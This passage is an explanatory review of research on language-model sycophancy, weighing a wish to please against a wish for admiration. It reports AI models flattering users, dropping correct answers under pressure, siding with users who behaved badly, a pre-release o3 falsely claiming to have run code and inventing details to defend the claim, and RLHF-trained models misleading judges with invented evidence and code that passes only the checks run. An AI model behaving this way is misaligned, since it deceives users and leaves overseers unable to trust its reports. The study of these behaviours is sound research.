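People don't reward every well-meant lie, however. *Paternalistic Lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) compared lies that clearly benefited the person deceived with *paternalistic* lies, where the liar has to assume that the lie helps. People appreciated the first kind but penalised the second. They doubted that paternalistic liars meant well, and thought the liars violated their autonomy and misjudged what they wanted.

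Praise for a bad poem is usually paternalistic in this sense, because you don't know whether your friend would rather have a pleasant evening or learn that her second stanza doesn't work. If she later finds out that you lied, she may think less of you. An admiration-seeker who expects her to find out therefore has a reason to be honest that a person who wants her to feel good tonight does not.

### Working harder for an audience

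At Princeton, 161 undergraduates had up to five minutes to earn money for a charity by pressing the X and Z keys in turn. Each pair of presses earned a cent at first and less later. The experimenters randomly assigned students to work in private or in public. At the end, students in the public condition had to tell the others in the room which charity they had worked for and how much they had raised.

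Some students also earned money for themselves, at the same rate as the charity. The table gives the average number of pairs pressed by students who believed other students thought well of their charity.

| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the charity only | 548 | 822 |
| Money for the student too | 740 | 702 |

Unpaid students worked 50% harder when others would hear about it. But they also pressed 548 pairs of keys in private, which suggests that an audience wasn't their only reason for working. That private effort shouldn't all be attributed to generosity, since students who thought their charity was unpopular still pressed some 200 to 300 pairs without pay, perhaps because they felt they had agreed to take part.

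The results for the unpopular charity also help rule out the idea that students were only showing off how fast they could type. If they were, an audience should have made them work harder for any charity. But when students were unpaid and thought the charity was unpopular, an audience made no significant difference.

Payment increased effort in private but not in public. The experimenters argue that payment spoils the good impression, because onlookers can't tell whether a paid student is working for the charity or for himself. In a separate test with large cash rewards, people averaged 1,290 pairs, so the students hadn't reached the limit of how fast they could press.

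In a similar study, 151 people cycled for charity at a gym at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Payment made them cycle about half a mile further in private and had no effect in public. This is weaker evidence, because the experimenters didn't randomise payment, and the difference between the two effects narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

An audience doesn't always change behaviour. In *Dishonesty under scrutiny*, Van de Ven and Villeval (2015) added an observer to a game in which a sender could profit by deceiving someone. Senders lied about as often when the observer knew their identity, could communicate with them, or could reveal the lie to the person deceived. In the main version, the observer's interests matched the sender's, but senders didn't lie less when those interests conflicted either. Perhaps they didn't much care what this observer thought of them.

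The Princeton experiment has an advantage over experiments on bad news because the people watching weren't the people being helped. If a student worked harder in public, it wasn't to make the others in the room feel good. With flattery, the same person usually both enjoys the praise and forms an opinion of whoever gives it.

### Insults and threatened egos

Bushman and Baumeister (1998), in *Threatened Egotism, Narcissism, Self-Esteem, and Direct and Displaced Aggression*, tested how narcissistic people respond to an insult. They measured students' narcissism, had them write an essay, and gave them either praise or a harsh insult, supposedly from another student. The students then played a competitive game in which they could punish an opponent with blasts of noise.

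Narcissistic students who had been insulted were exceptionally aggressive towards the person who insulted them. Narcissism made no difference when the opponent was an innocent third person, and ordinary self-esteem didn't predict aggression. The experimenters assigned the insults randomly, so they could show that the insults caused some of the aggression. They couldn't assign narcissism, and narcissistic students may differ from others in other relevant ways, such as how readily they get angry.

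A later review of 437 studies, *The Link Between Narcissism and Aggression* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2021), found an average correlation of 0.26 between narcissism and aggression. The correlation was stronger when somebody had provoked the participants, but it remained when nobody had, so a threatened ego can be only part of the explanation.

It is also unclear what the insult threatened. Someone who calls your essay terrible shows that he doesn't admire your writing, and you may well conclude that he doesn't like you either. To separate the two, an experimenter could have one critic say warmly that the essay is poor and another say coldly that it is brilliant. Someone who seeks admiration should mind the warm critic more, while someone who wants to be liked should mind the cold one more.

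Dependent people would presumably respond to criticism differently. If they fear losing support, they should try to repair the relationship, even by giving up a view they still hold. Reed and colleagues' apology game is weak evidence for this, but nobody insulted the players and they couldn't retaliate, so the result isn't directly comparable with Bushman and Baumeister's.

A fair comparison would give narcissistic and dependent people the same harsh comment on an essay they had written, and the same choice between defending the essay, apologising and punishing the critic. It would also vary whether they expected to see the critic again. Dependent people should apologise more when they need the critic's goodwill, while narcissistic people should care more about whether anyone else heard the insult.

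### What carries over to language models

People can act on one of these motives without the other. Some people paid to help a stranger who would never thank them, and the Princeton students worked harder when others would hear about it. But these were different people doing different things, and none of the experiments independently varied how the recipient would feel and what an audience would think. They therefore can't show how much each motive contributes to a single compliment. The students' unpaid effort suggests that a wish for credit often adds to other reasons for helping rather than just replacing them.

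Some of the designs would be easy to repeat on a language model. To adapt the waiting-room experiment, researchers could give a model a harsh verdict on a poem and have either the poet or a stranger ask about it. If the model softened the verdict only for the poet, that would count against a general habit of cheerful wording. The result wouldn't show whether the softening resembled pleasing or admiration-seeking, for the same reason that the original experiment couldn't.

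The Princeton design is more promising because it separates the person helped from the person watching. Suppose a model writes an unsigned comment for a poet to read, and an editor knows that the model wrote it. Researchers could tell the model that the poet loves praise, and vary whether the editor admires kindness or bluntness. The comment should depend on the poet's tastes if the model writes like someone who wants to please, and on the editor's if it writes like someone who wants to be admired.

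However, a model may take a remark about the editor's tastes as an instruction to write that way. To test for this, researchers would need to compare the original experiment with a version in which the editor has the same tastes but will never learn who wrote the comment. If the model followed the editor's tastes just as closely in that version, it would probably be following an implied instruction, and its behaviour would not be evidence that it cares about its image.

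The white-lie games carry over less well to language models. They identify generosity by making the liar lose money, and it is not obvious that losing a cent matters to a language model. Researchers could take away points instead, but they would first have to show that points affect the model's behaviour. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of these games, in which case it could reproduce the published answers.

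The insult experiment needs a different measure for language models, because a model in a chat window can't blast noise at anyone. Researchers can insult a model's answer, vary whether the criticism is right, and see whether the model defends the answer, concedes or becomes curt.

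## Behavioural experiments on language models

If a user tells a language model that a poem it has just written is bad, a model that behaves like someone who wants to please should back down, criticise the poem and perhaps compliment the user's taste in poetry. A model that behaves like someone who wants admiration should instead defend the poem, point out its merits and become less friendly towards the user.

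Neither pattern is a perfect sign of the drive behind it, since someone who wants to be admired for modesty will also give way. Researchers have tested several parts of this comparison, but seldom in order to compare the two drives.

Many of the tests go back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied five AI assistants. The researchers challenged the assistants' correct answers, suggested wrong ones, and asked for feedback on texts that the user claimed to like, dislike or have written.

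### Giving way to "Are you sure?"

In the best-known test, a model answers a question correctly and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The user gives no reason and suggests no other answer. Chat models drop the correct answer on 10% to 80% of questions, depending on the model and the wording, according to studies that Yao and colleagues cite.

Giving up an answer when someone doubts it looks like a wish to please, but a sensible person might also reconsider. One way to tell the difference is to compare how often someone gives up right and wrong answers. Someone trying to keep the peace should give up both about equally often, whereas someone who is reconsidering should mostly give up wrong ones.

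In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) counted both. He gave multiple-choice questions to four small open models, challenged every answer, let the model reply up to a fixed length, then recorded its final choice. The table shows results for three of the models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Longest reply (tokens) | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
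|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

When the Qwen models were allowed to reason, they gave up wrong answers more than three times as often as right ones after being challenged, and the challenge made them more accurate. OLMo's gains in accuracy are too small to distinguish from chance.

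Whether a challenge helps also depends on how good the model was to begin with. If a model gets a share $a$ of the questions right at first, corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and drops a share $k$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the change in accuracy is $0.34 \times 0.432 - 0.66 \times 0.136$, or about 0.057. The change is positive when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$, here about 76%. On questions easy enough to push $a$ above that threshold, a model with the same tendencies would lose accuracy, because it would have more right answers to lose. A benchmark that reports only the loss could therefore make a model look more sycophantic just because the questions were easy.

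Low confidence does not explain all of the caving. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B dropped 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. Models also tend to be less confident of their wrong answers, so if a model drops wrong answers more often than right ones, this may partly reflect giving way when confidence is low rather than reconsidering.

OLMo behaved more like a nervous person. By Lee's measure, it conceded to the user in words but kept its correct answer about 80% of the time. It dropped another 19.7% of its correct answers, so it seems to have kept almost none without conceding in words. The Qwen models hardly ever conceded in words while keeping their answer.

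A model that tells a user she is right and then repeats the answer she objected to may be placating her, but it could also be following a verbal habit. When Lee made OLMo choose again immediately, without writing a reply, it never changed an answer, right or wrong. The model may apologise automatically, and writing the apology may sometimes lead it to change its answer.

These are small models, and Lee used only one challenge. But his results cast doubt on how some benchmarks count sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) points out that SycEval, a benchmark from 2025, treats any change in correctness as sycophancy, even when a model corrects a mistake after a valid objection. SycEval reports changes toward and away from the correct answer separately but combines them in its overall rate. It also grades only correctness, so a model can pass while giving the user undeserved praise.

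SycEval's simplest challenge also demands a "CONCISE response!!!", which, if Lee is right, hides much of the self-correction. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that SycEval compares this challenge, which names no alternative answer, with a prompt that does name one, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the pressure's timing from that of its content.

### The user's displeasure and the user's answer

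Naming an answer matters a great deal. "You're wrong, it's Paris" expresses disapproval and also gives information. A person who wants to please should respond to the disapproval.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the two by asking small and medium-sized open models short factual questions and varying the user's follow-up. The user asked again, agreed, said that the answer was wrong without offering another, or stated an answer with or without saying that the model was wrong.

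Models often switched to the answer the user stated, whether or not it was right and whether or not the user expressed disapproval. Supplying the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking the model again or agreeing with it. When the user said only "I think that's wrong", models abandoned some right answers but corrected almost no wrong ones.

Tran's finding that asking again achieves little is less striking because the user also told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. However, Qwen2.5-7B made 81 errors that persisted when the question was repeated once, and repeating it up to turn five corrected only two of them. Starting a new chat corrected none, while stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing.

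Lee's models corrected many errors after a bare challenge, while Tran's corrected almost none. The difference may come from the format. Tran's user asked for brief answers, which left little room for reasoning, and the questions called for recalled facts, which a model can't work out by reasoning longer if it hasn't learned them.

If disapproval alone has so little effect, that supports Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's view that models mostly treat what the user says as information. However, adopting a user's answer is also the most obvious way to please them, and a user who names no answer gives the model nothing specific to agree with.

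One of Tran's measurements fits pleasing better. He asked Qwen2.5-7B how likely its current answer was to be true. When it had given up a right answer for the user's wrong one, this probability was 0.85 lower on average than before the switch. A model that had treated the user's claim as good evidence should have rated its new answer as likely. Qwen2.5-7B seems instead to have gone along with an answer it rated as probably false, much as a person might praise a friend's poem without thinking it good. It is a small model, though, and Tran took this measurement on only one set of questions.

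### Praising the user's work

Praise is a better test of whether a model is trying to please than agreement on facts, because a model that concedes a factual point may believe it. A poem's quality doesn't depend on who asks about it, so if a model praises the same poem more when the user claims to have written it, that suggests it is trying to please the user.

Sharma and colleagues ran a feedback test similar to the waiting-room experiment. They asked AI assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematical problems, keeping each text the same but changing what the user said about it. The assistants were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it or not to have written it.

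The authorship condition is more informative because the fact that a user wrote a poem is hardly evidence that it is good, whereas her liking it is slight evidence. Her authorship does mean that criticism might hurt her. The result counts against the idea that the model simply words all its feedback cheerfully but, like the waiting-room experiment, it can't show whether the model is trying to spare her feelings or to keep her good opinion.

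Vennemeyer and colleagues divided models' excessive praise into praise of the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") and the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). In all four models they tested, most of the excessive praise was for the outcome, and far less was for the person or the process.

They also sorted praise by the quality it attributed to the user. Praise for insight, such as calling an argument nuanced or profound, was the most common kind and the most often excessive, while praise for getting something done was usually deserved. In one example, a supposed therapist defended a moral judgement by writing that "being there seems better than walking away", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 called this a nuanced answer that most people wouldn't arrive at naturally.

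Praise for hidden depths can serve either drive, because it pleases the writer and makes the reader look perceptive for finding them. A literary critic who wanted admiration might well praise bad poems this way. But he would presumably adjust his praise to his audience, since an expert is more likely than a beginner to find it silly. Someone who wanted experts to feel good would presumably adjust it too, because people can find excessive praise patronising.

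The models adjusted their praise very little to how able the user seemed. On moral questions and pseudo-profound statements, they praised users who seemed highly able about as readily as those who didn't. On questions with clear answers, Claude praised the users who seemed least able in 68% of replies and those who seemed most able in about 51%, while GPT-5.4's rate barely changed. Vennemeyer and colleagues also divided conversations into ten groups by how much praise was deserved. From the bottom group to the top, the amount of praise deserved in GPT-5.4's conversations rose about two-hundredfold, from 0.04 to 8.12, but the amount it gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87.

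Praise that changes so little with the audience looks more like a habit than a skilled attempt to please or impress. The exact size of the mismatch depends on how Vennemeyer and colleagues judged what each contribution deserved. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled replies independently agreed only moderately with the researchers (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

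The models did respond to one cue, the added question "What do you think?", which raised GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2% and Claude's from 10.0% to 13.9%. People who ask that question often want reassurance, so a model that seeks to please should respond to it. But the user is also asking for an evaluation, and a model that evaluates more contributions has more chances to overrate them. This second explanation fits Claude's result less well, because Claude praised users slightly less often when they asked, but a larger share of its praise was excessive.

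### What users reward

Models also take users' side in disputes. Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, using three collections of messages. One consisted of 2,000 Reddit posts by people the community judged to have behaved badly, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Another consisted of statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models affirmed 47% of them.

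Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how users respond. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where most people thought they were in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

People who talked to the sycophantic model about their own conflicts felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, people rated sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They were also 13% more likely to want to use the model again in the two experiments where Cheng and colleagues reported this as a percentage.

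Sycophantic replies also raised participants' trust in the model's ability by 6% to 8% and in its integrity by 6% to 9%. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

Flattery makes users feel good about themselves, and it also makes them think the flatterer is capable and honest. Taking users' side would therefore serve both a person who wanted only to please them and one who wanted only their admiration. Among strangers with a grievance, telling people they are right would be a good way, even for a narcissist, to gain a reputation for good judgement.

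These experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as affirming. They therefore can't show how much affirmation raised users' opinion of the model or how much disapproval lowered it.

Sharma and colleagues studied about 15,000 pairs of replies in which people had chosen the one they preferred. They had GPT-4 label each reply for qualities such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then worked out which qualities predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. In a separate test, both people and preference models trained on human choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

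Some raters may prefer agreement because they think that anyone who agrees with them must be right. These raters reward the model for seeming competent, even if they don't feel flattered.

### Models trained to be warm

If pleasing people conflicts with being accurate, training a model to be warmer should make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this on five models, from the small Llama-8b to OpenAI's GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They collected 3,667 replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content, and trained the models on the rewritten replies.

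The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. When a user stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" about the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

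Any further training might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warmth therefore seems to have caused most of the damage, even though the rewriting instructions required the facts to stay the same and a check of 50 replies was meant to confirm that they had.

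The researchers then added a sentence about the user's feelings or the user's attitude toward the model. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals in each case.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |

Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

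The result for sadness fits a wish to please, since a sad user has more need of cheering up. It also fits a wish to *look* kind, because contradicting a sad person looks unkind. Ibrahim and colleagues defined warmth as the degree to which replies lead users to infer good intentions. In the terms of the polite-speech model, they trained the models on the outward signs of kindness. The loss of accuracy shows that this training also made the models agree with users more, but not whether the agreement resembles a wish to please or a wish to look kind.

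The result for admiration is more relevant to this comparison but harder to interpret. A person who craves admiration and already has it might make fewer errors because they are careful not to lose it. But a deferential user may also seem less in need of comfort, and a message that treats the model as an authority may prompt the careful style in which authorities write. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that varies admiration and vulnerability separately, for example by including users who admire the model and are miserable.

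### Defending and favouring its own work

The evidence that models behave like admiration-seekers is weaker, because most of it consists of results that would look like vanity in a person but have other explanations in a model.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview were both stubborn and easily swayed. A model grew more confident in an answer because it had already chosen it, and so it resisted changing its mind. Yet it also gave much more weight to advice that contradicted its answer than to advice that supported it. The researchers could measure these effects cleanly because they could ask a model for its confidence without letting it remember its earlier judgement, which is impossible with a person.

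A narcissist would be expected to give criticism too little weight, so only the model's stubbornness resembles admiration-seeking, and stubbornness doesn't require a wish for esteem. People also stick with their choices in private because they prefer to be consistent, and training a model to continue a text clearly encourages consistency with what the text already contains.

Language models used as graders often favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to compare summaries of news articles without telling them who wrote each one. GPT-4 and Llama 2 picked out their own summaries more often than chance and tended to rate them higher than human judges did. The favouritism grew as the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better.

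This preference doesn't show that the grader was seeking admiration, even if it resembles pride. The grader gained no credit when its summary won, because nobody learned that it was the author. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) offers another explanation. Models gave higher marks than people did to text that the models found predictable, whether or not they had written it. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so this tendency would lead it to favour its own work without any concern for authorship.

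A strong model that rates its own answer above a weak model's isn't biased if its answer is better. Tests of self-preference therefore need questions with known answers, or texts of equal quality, to separate bias from accurate rating.

Anthropic has released benchmarks for self-preferential bias and for what it calls delusional sycophancy, and ran both on the same sixteen models. If the models that most favour themselves were also the most sycophantic, that would suggest a shared cause, though the cause might only be a general lack of judgement. A single approval drive would look less likely if the two rankings were unrelated.

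### Claiming too much and looking right

Some models claim to have done work they haven't done. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 and published the results as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The model could not run code in these conversations, but it often claimed to have done so, in one case on its own laptop. When users questioned these claims, it frequently made up further details to defend them.

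o3's behaviour is closer to what one would expect of an admiration-seeker than anything in the tests of sycophancy. Like Aristotle's boaster, it made exaggerated claims, and it stood by them when questioned, whereas someone who wanted to please would have apologised. But boasters can have different motives. Someone who says he has checked the figures may want to seem diligent, to stop you worrying, or just to finish the job and get paid.

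The last of these motives has a close counterpart in training. If a model is rewarded for answers that look correct, and answers look more correct when they seem to rest on a calculation, training will favour claims to have done the calculation, even if the model doesn't represent anyone's opinion of it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human approval and then asked people to judge their answers within a time limit. People approved of more of the models' answers after the training, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18.3 on programming problems.

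The trained models became better at seeming right. When answering questions about a text, they invented evidence or cited it selectively, and built consistent arguments for wrong answers. On the programming problems, they wrote incorrect programs that passed the few checks the judges ran. The models were small by today's standards, but the mechanism does not seem to depend on their size.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, judges marked a model's answers, and the reward did not depend on what they thought of the model itself. The model resembles a student bluffing through an oral exam, who may want the examiner to think him brilliant or may just want to pass. If he would bluff equally well in front of a machine that marks answers and forgets them, he wants the mark rather than admiration. The experiment therefore supports explaining the model's behaviour by a reward for looking right, and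 gives no separate reason to believe in anything like a wish for esteem.

Rewarding models for good ratings might also explain why they grovel in one conversation and bluff in another. In a matter of taste, or where the user has already stated a view, agreeing easily earns a good rating. Where the user wants a working program and can check only part of it, a confident account of how well it works earns a better rating than agreement does. The same reward could therefore produce what looks like pleasing or admiration-seeking, depending on what the rater can see.

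### Moving the credit

None of these experiments tests how a model answers when someone else will get the credit. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad came closest when they told models that the user would never see the answer, but then the model could neither get credit nor please the user. Cheng and colleagues told some readers that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Readers thought better of replies they believed a person had written, but a model had already produced the text, so the label could affect only the readers.

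To test for admiration-seeking, researchers would have to tell the model itself that the credit will go elsewhere. Suppose a website for amateur poets publishes a model's comments under the name of a different AI system. The poets enjoy the comments as much as ever, but any admiration goes to the other system. Researchers could compare these comments with ones the model writes under its own name, and could separately tell it that a particular poet dislikes praise. The table shows the expected results if the model's behaviour followed a single pattern.

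| Pattern | Another system gets the credit | The poet dislikes praise |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing from sympathy | Praises as much | Praises less |
| Admiration-seeking | Has no reason to praise | Praises less, if bluntness wins her respect |
| Habit | Praises as much | Praises as much |

The design needs both changes, because a model that praised out of habit would also keep praising when it got no credit. The poet who dislikes praise would help to separate habit from a wish to please, provided that the model didn't simply treat her dislike as an instruction. Researchers would also need to check that the model had registered who would get the credit, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad did for their audiences.

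A simpler experiment would present the same poem to a model as the user's, as the model's own and as a stranger's. A model that seeks to please should praise the poem most when it is presented as the user's and no more as its own than as a stranger's, while one that seeks admiration should praise it more when it is presented as its own. None of the work described here combines these comparisons. Sharma and colleagues varied whether the user had written a text, and studies of self-preference compare a model's own texts with other people's.

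Resentment of critics is also largely unmeasured. The challenge tests record whether a model changes its answer, but rarely what it does next. An experiment could have a user call the model's poem worthless and then ask for feedback on a poem of her own. Someone who wanted to please would try harder to be nice about it, whereas the narcissistic students in Bushman and Baumeister's experiment would have welcomed the chance to retaliate.

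## Personality tests and internal measurements of language models

In *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, Cadei and Internò (2025) propose that developers increasingly train language models on text from conversations in which people rewarded earlier models for politeness and agreement. Each generation of models would then flatter and agree a little more than the last. They compare the models to Ovid's Narcissus, who is entranced by his own reflection, and users to Echo, who can only repeat what others say.

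This hypothesis uses one name for both admiration-seeking and pleasing. Cadei and Internò define *social desirability bias* as presenting oneself in a socially acceptable way to win approval, and they link it to the idealised self-image that narcissists use to get validation. But they also treat a rise in this bias as a sign that models put users' satisfaction ahead of objectivity, which concerns how users feel rather than how the model looks. A model that repeats users' opinions might also be better compared to Echo, who repeats others' words in the myth, than to Narcissus.

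### A score for social desirability

Cadei and Internò collected published personality-test results for 31 models released between 2020 and 2025. The tests measured the Big Five traits. After rescaling each trait to run from 0 to 1, they combined the five into a single score:

$$\text{SDB} = \frac{O + C + A - N - E + 2}{5}$$

The letters stand for openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness, neuroticism and extraversion. Adding 2 and dividing by 5 keeps the score between 0 and 1. The score rose by 0.0466 a year, a trend that chance alone would be very unlikely to produce.

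Because the score is a sum, one can calculate each trait's contribution to its rise. Conscientiousness, for example, rose by 0.0773 a year and contributed a fifth of that, 0.0155, or about a third of the total rise.

| Trait | Change per year | Contribution to the score | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | +0.0773 | 0.0155 | 33% |
| Agreeableness | +0.0576 | 0.0115 | 25% |
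| Neuroticism | −0.0554 | 0.0111 | 24% |
| Openness | +0.0316 | 0.0063 | 14% |
| Extraversion | −0.0109 | 0.0022 | 5% |

The change in extraversion is too small to distinguish from zero.

The largest part of the trend therefore comes from models describing themselves as more organised and dependable, which has little to do with flattery. Agreeableness, the trait closest to pleasing, accounts for a quarter. Counting extraversion as undesirable is odd, since many people would like to seem outgoing, but it makes little difference to the result. The score would still rise by about 0.042 a year if extraversion counted as desirable.

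The models became more agreeable while their extraversion stayed flat, which doesn't fit a drift towards grandiose narcissism, because grandiose narcissists tend to be extraverted and disagreeable. The models' neuroticism also fell, which doesn't fit vulnerable narcissism, since vulnerable narcissists are easily hurt. Communal narcissism is harder to rule out, because communal narcissists would also describe themselves as warm and considerate.

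This argument assumes that traits occur together in models as they do in people, which may be false. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, altered the internal activity of 14 models to push them towards one Big Five trait at a time. The other traits changed too, but not in the combinations that a standard theory of human personality predicts. A model could therefore resemble an admiration-seeker in some respects without being extraverted.

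The trend also doesn't show that newer models score higher because they learned from other models' conversations. *The Company You Keep* (2026) cites research in which models with alignment training scored as more agreeable, and less narcissistic and manipulative, than versions with pretraining alone. If newer models have had more or better alignment training, that alone would raise their scores. The published results also came from four different tests, so part of the trend could arise because newer models took different tests from older ones.

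### Asking models about narcissism

A more direct approach is to give models a narcissism scale. On the usual scales, respondents rate how far they agree with a series of statements, so a sycophantic model's habit of agreeing can look like narcissism. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, cite research in which models often agreed with both "I am extrovert" and "I am introvert".

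Popa and colleagues used a test called TRAIT, which avoids this problem by describing a situation and offering four responses, two of them typical of someone high in the trait being measured. It has about 1,000 situations for each trait in the *Dark Triad*, which consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation for personal gain). A model's score is the percentage of situations in which it chooses a response typical of the trait.

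Popa and colleagues tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the baseline condition, they told the models that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them. The median score was highest for Machiavellianism, lower for narcissism and close to zero for psychopathy. They also cite an earlier study of GPT-4, Llama 2 and older models that found elevated narcissism. The models in that study answered a questionnaire by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, so a habit of agreeing may explain part of the difference.

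The researchers then gave the models reasons to look good or bad, without telling them how to answer. To encourage them to look good, they described an assessment for a job at a psychological treatment centre, or a court review that could ease custody restrictions. To encourage them to look bad, they described an assessment for an executive post that involved decisions harmful to employees, or a forensic evaluation in which signs of impairment might lead to treatment instead of punishment.

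Most models gave less narcissistic answers when there was a reason to look good and more narcissistic ones when there was a reason to look bad. The job descriptions affected the answers more, and more consistently, than the legal ones.

Explicit instructions had a much larger effect. When Popa and colleagues told the models to present themselves as ruthless for the executive job, narcissism and Machiavellianism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models. They did not test explicit instructions to look good. GPT-4.1 gave no usable answer to many items under explicit instructions, particularly in the legal scenario, possibly because its safety training led it to refuse.

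A person who changes his self-description to suit an assessor is managing his image. An admiration-seeker would do this, but so would anyone who needs the job, whether or not he cares about being admired. A model might also just be giving the answers it predicts a sensible applicant would give. The models' answers became more ruthless when the job called for ruthlessness, so they were at least not consistently aimed at looking kind.

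The experiment can't show how much an audience mattered, because the baseline differed from the other conditions both in promising privacy and in mentioning no job or court case. A cleaner version would keep the treatment-centre job and vary only whether anyone would read the answers. Cadei and Internò cite a related finding that models gave more socially desirable answers when they received many test questions at once. The suggested explanation is that a long list of questions makes a personality test easier to recognise, but a model could recognise a test without wanting the tester's good opinion.

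### Training models to answer like narcissists

Researchers can also make a model more narcissistic and see what else changes. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on questionnaires for the Dark Triad traits. For narcissism, they used the 40 items of the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, each paired with the most narcissistic answer. They reworded some items to make half the target answers "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so a model couldn't do well just by learning to agree.

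They then tested the models on other questionnaires, moral dilemmas and a lying game based partly on Erat and Gneezy's. The table compares the original models' average with that of the versions trained on narcissism.

| Measure | Original | After narcissism training |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.69 |
| Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 3.81 |
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.36 |
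| Understanding others' feelings (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 4.16 |
| Lies that gain at another's expense (out of 3) | 1.03 | 1.62 |
| Honesty that benefits another (out of 3) | 2.41 | 1.81 |

The questionnaire that measured the traits shared no items with the training data, so the models hadn't just memorised their answers. But training on narcissism raised the other two traits at least as much as it raised narcissism. The training seems to have produced a generally unpleasant character that doesn't obviously seek admiration.

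Lulla and colleagues argue that the trained models mirror the behaviour of people with the same traits, and they tested people on the same measures. For narcissism, the human results showed little for the models to mirror. Predictions of people's narcissism from their other scores and behaviour were slightly worse than guessing the average for everyone (a cross-validated R² of −0.09). Like the models, narcissists in the sample tended to tell more selfish lies and to report understanding others' feelings better, but these links were weak.

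Lulla and colleagues didn't test flattery, so it is unknown whether narcissistic training changes how much a model flatters its users. The training might reduce flattery. Grandiose narcissists aren't especially warm, so the trained models might be ruder about a bad poem. But it might also increase flattery, because the models describe themselves as better at reading people and lie more when they gain from it, which could help them flatter users to get something in return.

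Lulla and colleagues also trained versions on the *least* narcissistic answer to each item. An easy test would be to give both versions of a model the same bad poem, ideally varying whether the poet admires kindness or bluntness. However, all the trained models became so prone to short answers that they followed ordinary instructions poorly. Researchers would probably have to retrain them with normal conversations mixed in before running this test.

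### Finding and steering directions inside a model

The tests so far depend on what a model writes, and two models can write the same thing for different reasons. Researchers can also look at a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Each of the model's many layers updates these numbers for every word or part of a word.

To find out how a model represents praise, researchers can collect its activations for replies that praise the user and for similar replies that don't. They average each set and subtract one average from the other:

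$$w = \text{mean}(h \text{ with praise}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ without praise})$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, and $w$ is called a *difference-in-means direction*.

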